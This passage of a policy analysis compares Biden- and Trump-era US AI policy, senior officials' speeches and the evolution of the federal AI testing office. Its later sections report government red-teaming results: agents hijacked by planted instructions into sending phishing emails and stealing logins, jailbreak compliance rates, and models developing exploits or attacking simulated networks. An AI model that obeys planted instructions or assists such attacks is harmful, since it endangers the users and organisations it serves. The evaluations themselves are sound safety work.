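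The two administrations were furthest apart on international rules. Biden instructed the State Department to promote shared definitions and standards consistent with existing agreements, including a UN resolution and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. He justified this by citing treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the arrangements for governing the internet. These are precedents for countries managing a danger together, which is closer to shared-threat framing than anything in the Action Plan.

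The 2025 Action Plan listed the UN and the G7 among bodies whose efforts had too often produced "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It called for American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence, and did not propose leaving them. For export controls, it preferred agreements among smaller groups of countries to relying only on treaty organizations.

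Biden's approach was also partly competitive. Soliman, who favoured it, described its norm-building as a way to counter Beijing and restrain European regulators. But the State Department's strategy was supposed to include guidance on engaging with competitors. The Action Plan has no equivalent, and its discussion of international governance presents China only as an influence to resist.

### Military use

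Both presidents' officials wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. NSM-25 orders agencies to simplify procurement, recruit specialists and share computing resources. The Action Plan adds a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, a programme to automate office work at the Pentagon, and agreements giving the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also calls for regular comparisons of how fast the American, competitor and adversary security establishments are adopting AI. It says the United States must adopt AI "aggressively" to keep its military preeminence. Biden had used the word "preeminence" about technology.

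Biden attached more procedural requirements to AI adoption than Trump did. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards, keep annual inventories of high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers, though they could obtain waivers from the minimum precautions. Trump's 2026 memorandum contains no comparable list, but it requires systems to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders responsible for lawful use, and calls for new testing methods.

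Observers disagree about how large a change this is. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the new memorandum, especially in how it keeps humans in the chain of command accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump's promises to respect rights give agencies little idea of how to do so. Both views fit the text, which preserves the principle of human responsibility but removes much of the administrative detail that would have let outsiders see whether agencies were following it. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

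### Model testing, interpretability and biosecurity

The word "safety" occurs dozens of times in Biden's memorandum but only once in the main text of Trump's Action Plan, in the phrase "safety-critical". Several of the plan's recommendations nevertheless deal with dangers that safety researchers had been warning about.

The 2025 Action Plan warned that the most powerful models could soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI, the renamed AISI, lead evaluations of these risks together with developers. Biden's 2024 memorandum had given AISI much the same task, but its list of risks also included a model's ability to act maliciously on its own, which the corresponding passage in the Action Plan omits.

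The justification for testing AI models changed more than the tests did. Biden had wanted to assess and reduce AI's risks partly to realize its benefits and preserve American leadership. Trump's advisers reasoned that because America was ahead, dangers found in its models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess. Testing American models thus became a way to learn about the rival as well as to protect the public. The advisers also recommended examining adversaries' systems for hidden weaknesses.

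The 2025 Action Plan says that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), on methods for keeping AI under control, and on making systems resistant to attack. The stated purpose is to let the military use AI where lives are at stake. NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum, had also told agencies to prioritize interpretability, but within a broader research agenda that included privacy and civil liberties.

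The Action Plan's biosecurity section is stricter than Biden's memorandum in one respect. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The government would enforce this instead of accepting voluntary assurances. Biden had directed agencies to support work on screening algorithms and to develop guidance on risky research. The Action Plan only recommended the requirement, so its effect depended on later action.

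In these passages, Trump's advisers still addressed safety, but they covered a narrower range of harms than Biden had, keeping the risks that fit most easily into national security. Biden had asked AISI for guidance on models that people could use to harass or impersonate others, and had included discrimination among the risks of government AI. The Action Plan addresses deepfakes, mainly as false evidence in court, but largely omits the social harms that Biden associated with biased or intrusive AI.

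### Continuity or a break

The Diplomat found the Action Plan's policies less unusual than its language. It saw continuity with Biden in export controls, federal support for AI infrastructure, and a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. It suggested that any other president would probably have proposed the export packages for allies. It also noted that the plan resembles China's 2017 AI strategy in trying to secure the whole supply chain and push AI into every industry. If the two governments are learning from each other, some of the similarity between Biden's and Trump's policies may come from both administrations watching the same competitor.

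Other sources support this reading. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), written before the Action Plan, found "a significant degree of continuity" across both Trump administrations and Biden's, including in chip controls and high-level contact with Beijing. In a charter for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) observed that the plan matched many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report, released with the involvement of the Democrat Ted Lieu, including those for wider access to computing, AI education and better evaluations. The committee's Republican majority had an interest in presenting the plan as common ground, but readers can easily confirm the overlap on these points in the plan itself.

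The evidence for a break between the Biden and Trump administrations concerns regulation and work with other countries. The Diplomat identified Trump's removal of testing and reporting duties as a major difference, along with his lack of interest in clean energy and in Biden's language of democratic values. The Action Plan also recommends that agencies repeal rules that hinder AI, consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome laws, and review consumer protection cases opened under Biden. Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, contains nothing comparable. However, the two documents differ less on developers' duties than the two administrations do, because the memorandum relied on voluntary tests and Biden's compulsory reporting came from his 2023 order.

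Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, sees a different kind of break in the 2026 memorandum. He contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body and shared international norms with Trump's decision to bring testing inside the security agencies. His point about norms is well supported, but the one about testing needs qualifying, because Biden had also ordered security agencies to run classified tests and had explicitly left them to evaluate the systems they wanted to use.

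How cautious Trump's policy looks also depends on what it is compared with. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared his memorandum with Biden's and described a shift in priority from governance to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it with Trump's relatively hands-off approach to AI companies in 2025 and found it more cautious. Both can be right, because by mid-2026 Trump was asking for more assurance than he had in his first months but still giving agencies far fewer instructions about rights and international norms than Biden had.

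## Speeches by senior officials, including Vance in Paris

Speeches are evidence of how officials justify a policy to particular listeners. A speaker picks the arguments most likely to persuade the audience and may leave out others that mattered more in the government's decision. Officials under both Biden and Trump adjusted what they said about China to suit the occasion.

### Sullivan and Harris

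Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the administration's chip policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the national security commission on AI. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

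This made China's progress a problem in itself. The United States could stay two generations ahead while China improved, as long as American companies improved too, but wanting the largest possible lead gave it a reason to hold China back. Sullivan also cited that year's controls on exports to Russia as proof that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries". He did not name China in either passage, and mentioned it only twice in the speech, but his listeners would have known that he meant China when he described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

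Harris gave a very different speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and that these threats "demand global action". She suggested that AI could also be an existential threat to individuals, such as an old man who lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm or a young father sent to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover this "full spectrum" of risk. A White House briefing note, published by the American Presidency Project (2023), listed that definition among the speech's three goals.

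Harris announced the creation of AISI, reported that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on responsible military AI, and called for "a common set of understandings among nations". She did not mention China, competitors or a race. Talk of beating China would have been off topic, and awkward because Chinese officials were attending the summit. The speech is almost entirely shared-threat framing, although Harris also hoped American domestic policy would become a model for other countries.

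On 24 October 2024, Sullivan presented Biden's national security memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington. He chose the venue to speak directly to people who work in national security, according to the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024). The memorandum does not name China, but Sullivan named it eight times in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), mostly as "the PRC" (People's Republic of China). He said the United States could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He also warned that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that rivals were trying to leapfrog the country's military and intelligence capabilities.

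Sullivan also asked the officers to care about safety, arguing that people are slow to use systems they don't trust and that the country had to move quickly "in today's strategic landscape". He compared the memorandum's safeguards to early railway safety standards, which had allowed trains to run faster. He mentioned the administration's first AI talks with Chinese officials and a UN resolution on AI that China had co-sponsored, and said that Washington should always be willing to talk. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said Biden's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively enough to avoid conflict.

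Biden's officials mostly used rivalry language with security audiences and safety language with international and civil society audiences. Three speeches by two people cannot show that the audience caused the difference, since competition with China was more central to Sullivan's job than to Harris's. But Harris's own language shifted, and in her January 2025 statement on Biden's data centre order she stressed American leadership.

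### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, during his first trip abroad as vice president. Vance (2025) said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which an earlier summit had been named after. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

This change of subject was a smaller departure than it sounded. French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit with India's prime minister, had already made innovation and investment central themes, along with environmental sustainability and wide access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The French had also dropped "safety" from the summit's title before Trump took office.

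Vance then listed four priorities. He wanted American AI to remain the best in the world and the choice of other countries. He wanted governments to avoid excessive regulation, which he said could kill the industry as it was taking off. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. He also wanted AI to create jobs for American workers. Only the goal of staying ahead requires a foreign competitor, and the other three would have appealed to Republican voters even if China had no AI industry.

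On American leadership, the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes Vance as saying that the United States had every component of "the full AI stack", from chip design to algorithms and applications. He presented this partly as an offer to countries that wanted to work with American companies. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) summarized his message as saying that there was room for others "on the Trump train", but that they could be left behind without hesitation.

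Vance spent much of the speech on Europe's rules. He said the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that", as quoted in CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He criticized the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks, and its data protection law, which he said burdened smaller companies with legal costs. He also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit companies that already dominate the industry.

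Commentators on the speech focused on this argument. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) described a vision that put innovation above regulation and international accords.

Later, Vance said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", as quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies, and that the administration would "block such efforts full stop". He warned the other governments present that partnering with such regimes would never benefit them and would chain their countries to an "authoritarian master".

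Vance gave security cameras and 5G equipment as examples of cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidize and export. American officials had warned allies for years about Chinese suppliers of both, but Vance did not name China, whose vice-premier was attending the summit.

Sullivan spoke more openly about competing with China in October 2024 than Vance did in Paris, but he was addressing American officers, so Harris's London speech is a fairer comparison. Both vice presidents addressed foreign audiences around an international AI summit, and neither named China. Harris asked governments to manage AI's dangers together and described no adversary, while Vance described one that his audience could easily identify and said little about the dangers of AI itself.

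### The summit declaration

The United States refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed the statement, which called for inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy AI. Britain also declined to sign, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI between the United States, Europe and China.

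Biden's government signed a declaration alongside China at the 2023 summit, and Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris. Rivalry with China may explain the refusal, but Trump's officials could have had other reasons to reject the text, whether or not China had signed. It contained language on inclusion and sustainability that the new administration was removing from American policy, and the officials may have disliked international AI rules of any kind.

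### Trump in Washington and at the United Nations

Trump presented the Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". The All-In podcast, which his AI adviser David Sacks co-presents, co-hosted the event, and many technology executives and investors attended. Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. He criticized technology companies for building factories in China and hiring workers in India, and called for a single federal standard on AI to replace differing state laws.

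Trump also said that AI companies could not succeed if they had to pay for every book and article their models learned from, and pointed out that China did not make its companies pay. Competition with China gave him an argument for something the industry already wanted, since AI developers facing copyright lawsuits stood to benefit financially.

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly for 37 minutes on 22 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He also announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

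This time Trump named China. He said that the United States was leading it "by a lot" and told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). The speech therefore contains rivalry framing in the strict sense. Trump also expressed some caution, saying that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely while the country led "safely and responsibly" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

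Much of Trump's case against oversight had nothing to do with China. He said that the people warning that AI would "kill us all" had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, traced the global warming claim to a 2018 UN report, which made no such prediction. Less than an hour before Trump spoke, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for more oversight of AI. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a non-issue.

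Trump also disagreed with some of the industry's leaders. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators full access, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown. More than 20 mostly European governments had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China backed them. Trump's objection to global oversight did not rule out talks with China, however. Days after the speech, the two countries announced their own dialogue on AI.

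### Rivalry as a reason or a justification

It is unclear from Vance's Paris speech whether the administration opposed AI rules because it feared they would help China catch up, or whether it wanted fewer rules anyway, for ideological or commercial reasons, and used competition with China to justify this.

Vance's list of priorities partly supports the idea that rivalry was the reason. He began with American leadership and promised to protect the country's AI and chips from adversaries. Trump made a similar connection at the UN when he rejected calls to slow down, arguing that whoever won the technology would win overall.

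But Vance's complaints about European law would have been just as strong without China, since the costs to American companies and the limits on speech would have been the same. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and did not mention China in that passage. Trump's government was also cutting regulation across the whole economy, so it needed no special reason to cut it for AI. Near the start of his UN speech, in a passage on jobs and incomes, Trump boasted of removing "every single unnecessary regulation and obstacle to doing business", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*.

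Sullivan started from the same rivalry with China but concluded that safety standards would help America move faster, so competition does not lead automatically to deregulation. To conclude that it calls for deregulation, officials must also believe that rules slow companies down more than they help. Trump's officials may have come to believe this by studying AI, or they may have long believed it about business in general.

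Hostility to international bodies explains the UN speech better than either reading does. If Trump opposed rules only because the race was close, the large lead he claimed should have made him more willing to accept some, though he might reply that light regulation had produced the lead. The idea that he was simply doing what AI companies wanted also fits poorly, because the heads of two leading ones were then asking for more oversight. His hostility to international bodies does not amount to a general dislike of government power. Roytburg reported that after Amodei's appeal, Trump had written on social media that his administration already had great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

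Cases where beating China and deregulating conflict would help show which motive matters more to officials. If they care most about beating China, they should accept some burdens on American companies when those burdens hurt China more, and they should become more open to safety rules as the American lead grows. If they mainly want deregulation, they should remove those burdens too and stop mentioning China when the rivalry supports a stricter rule. Internal records could also show whether officials considered the effect on China before deciding to drop a rule or brought it up only afterwards.

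The speeches are not enough to establish officials' motives, because different motives would have led to much the same words. Vance would have warned Europe against authoritarian suppliers whether he feared that it would buy Chinese AI or mainly wanted to protect American companies from European regulators. Officials who gave the same message may also have had different motives. The administration's actions when rules cost American companies money or slowed them down are better evidence, especially its treatment of model testing and of chip sales to China.

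## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government's office for testing AI models has worked under both administrations and had three names in three years. On Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

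### Testing by agreement

NIST writes technical standards and guidelines, and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to follow them. AISI likewise could not demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release, and a different Commerce office was responsible for the reporting duties in Biden's revoked order. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with AISI and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News.

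In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give AISI access to major new models before and after release. Early access let AISI's staff look for dangerous abilities while the developer could still address them, though the developer remained free to release the model.

This work continued after Trump took office. In February 2025 the institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, traced the idea to the company's dealings with AISI when the institute was new, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership continued through both of the institute's name changes.

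### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that he planned to reform AISI into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd charge against AISI, which had no regulatory power, but Lutnick may have meant Biden's AI policy as a whole. He still wanted AI systems to meet "our national security standards", so he was not rejecting security as a reason for testing.

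The statement gave CAISI six duties, and the first two resemble AISI's work most closely. The first was to help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The second was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security.

In those tests CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours risks that are easier to show in a test. A tester can show that a model helps a novice find a software flaw, but it is much harder to show in advance that people would lose control of a future system. Lutnick did not mention loss of control, though "such as" left CAISI free to study other risks.

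The third and fourth duties concerned other countries' AI. CAISI would compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess "the state of international AI competition". It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access) and "other covert, malicious behavior". Safety researchers worry about covert behaviour in any advanced model, but Lutnick raised it only as a danger of adversaries' AI.

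CAISI's fifth duty was to develop and run tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. This changed little, since Biden had already involved security agencies in testing.

CAISI's sixth duty was diplomatic, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Harris, by contrast, had announced AISI in a speech that called for common understandings among nations. Lutnick's clause on regulation seems aimed more at Europe than at China, given Vance's complaints in Paris four months earlier.

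| Subject | AISI under Biden | CAISI in Lutnick's statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Kept |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Tests before release | Tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | Tests could cover them | No mention | Dropped |
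| Models that act maliciously on their own | Among the risks to test for | Covert behaviour, in adversaries' systems only | Narrowed |
| Adversaries' AI | Not a main task | Comparison with American AI; search for flaws and foreign influence | Added |
| Other governments' AI rules | Common understandings on safety | Resistance to "burdensome" regulation | Reversed |

The dropped items are the ones Lutnick left out. Biden's 2024 security memorandum allowed the wider range of tests and remained in force until June 2026, so for a year the office's formal mandate was broader than the one its department had announced.

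Lutnick spoke only of adversaries and never named China. Seven weeks later, the Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish the results.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It covered models from DeepSeek, a developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests, some of them public and others CAISI's own.

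The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

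CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Lutnick presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". He said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The design has weaknesses, some of which matter more for Lutnick's conclusion than for CAISI's measurements. The models compared change from one finding to the next. For performance, CAISI compared the best American model with DeepSeek's V3.1. For hijacking and jailbreaks, it tested R1-0528 instead. For cost, it compared V3.1 with one American model of similar ability, which was 35 percent cheaper on average. Each choice is defensible, and using DeepSeek's most secure model for the security tests was generous to the company. But the headline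 finding, that DeepSeek lags in "performance, cost, security and adoption", could easily lead a reader to think that a single American model was better in every respect.

The propaganda test covered only Chinese government narratives, so it could not show whether American models favour Washington's. This made it a reasonable check for one kind of influence but a poor comparison of political bias in general. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek trailed American models and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. These findings can both be true, because a small total can grow quickly. However, differences in design are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94 percent to 8 percent.

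### Later Chinese models

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In December 2025 it called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. The gap varied by subject. Kimi scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on a set of mathematics competition problems, 93.1 percent to 91.8. CAISI also improved its propaganda test by asking questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so its censorship mostly affected Chinese-language users.

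In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) expressed the overall gap between US and Chinese models as one number. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing, and treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older, so CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months.

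That figure is less exact than it sounds. The method gives each model a single ability score, but V4 was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind at translating software between programming languages (44 percent to 78). CAISI also weighted its five subject areas equally, although V4's cybersecurity result came from a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind.

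CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which weakens the suspicion that it picked tests to make V4 look bad. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it harder for any developer to train a model on the answers. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick could hardly have used that result to show American dominance, so its publication suggests that CAISI's staff were not simply producing evidence for him.

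CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was also mixed. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out in June 2026, and about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, a marked change from the DeepSeek results. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software exploits step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

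CAISI acknowledged several limits in the GLM-5.2 study. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so users of Z.ai's service might get different results. It turned off some of the American models' safeguards when measuring their abilities, but not for the safety tests. The safety tests also understate the danger of a downloadable model, because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main test, an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it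 from trying. The two institutes called the results preliminary and noted that the network had no active defenders.

All five studies examined Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. Rivalry therefore influenced which models were studied, as the Action Plan had intended, and it probably explains the propaganda tests. It had less effect on the security tests, which would make sense for any widely available model. A downloadable system that can attack company networks endangers Chinese firms as well as American ones, so an international safety body could have used the K3 study with little change.

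### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the most worrying AI model was American, which would have given a government concerned only about China little reason for alarm. The Daily Signal reported that Anthropic limited access to its new Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. CAISI later reported that Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on a benchmark of exploit development, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

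In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government access to unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers as voluntary and focused on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. AISI's 2024 agreements had the same basic form, so the Trump administration was extending a practice inherited from Biden.

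The White House also prepared an executive order on testing before release and invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony at short notice. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he was worried that such a policy "could dull America's technological edge". He usually measured that edge against China's progress.

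Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026) called the May draft "nearly identical" in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change cut the time the government would have to examine a model before release from 90 days to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called this a "minor win" for the technology industry but noted that the order still contained many things the industry had complained about.

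In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, officials would create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spy agency, would use it to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers could then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

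No company has to take part. A clause in the order, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

The cancelled signing is one of the clearest cases in which Trump's concern about America's lead delayed a safety measure. But it is hard to judge how much the concern mattered, because he accepted most of the same text 12 days later. The shorter review may have convinced him that the cost to American companies would be small, or the companies may have used the argument about America's lead to get better terms. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* leaned toward the second explanation, and took the delay and softer wording as further signs of technology executives' "astonishing sway" over the White House.

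### The centre after the order

The June order left CAISI's role uncertain. It gave NIST and other agencies work to do within 60 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new reviews to build on CAISI's evaluations. But Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified tests, and the new process was classified and gave the most important decision to the NSA. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

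The Journal also reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story.

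Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 30 June. In a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He used the rivalry with China to argue for openness, while officials had cited the dangers of powerful models as a reason for secrecy.

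CAISI's studies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the reported instruction. The GLM-5.2 study is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it at least five weeks after the Journal's story. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. Both studies included American models only for comparison.

CAISI did stop publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The omission may have begun before the June instruction, since CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 covers only ability and cost. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the results had stopped, and pointed out that the Action Plan had specifically told CAISI to study censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). He also asked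 why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. The Hill reported that his ties to Anthropic were the reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his own job. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

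The third name came after Trump decided in September to call AI "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he supported industry self-regulation and promised to preserve the American lead over China. In October, Scale released the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for harmless or harmful ends. Government officials chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

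By November the centre still had no permanent director, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research, AP reported. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

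### A new name or a new purpose

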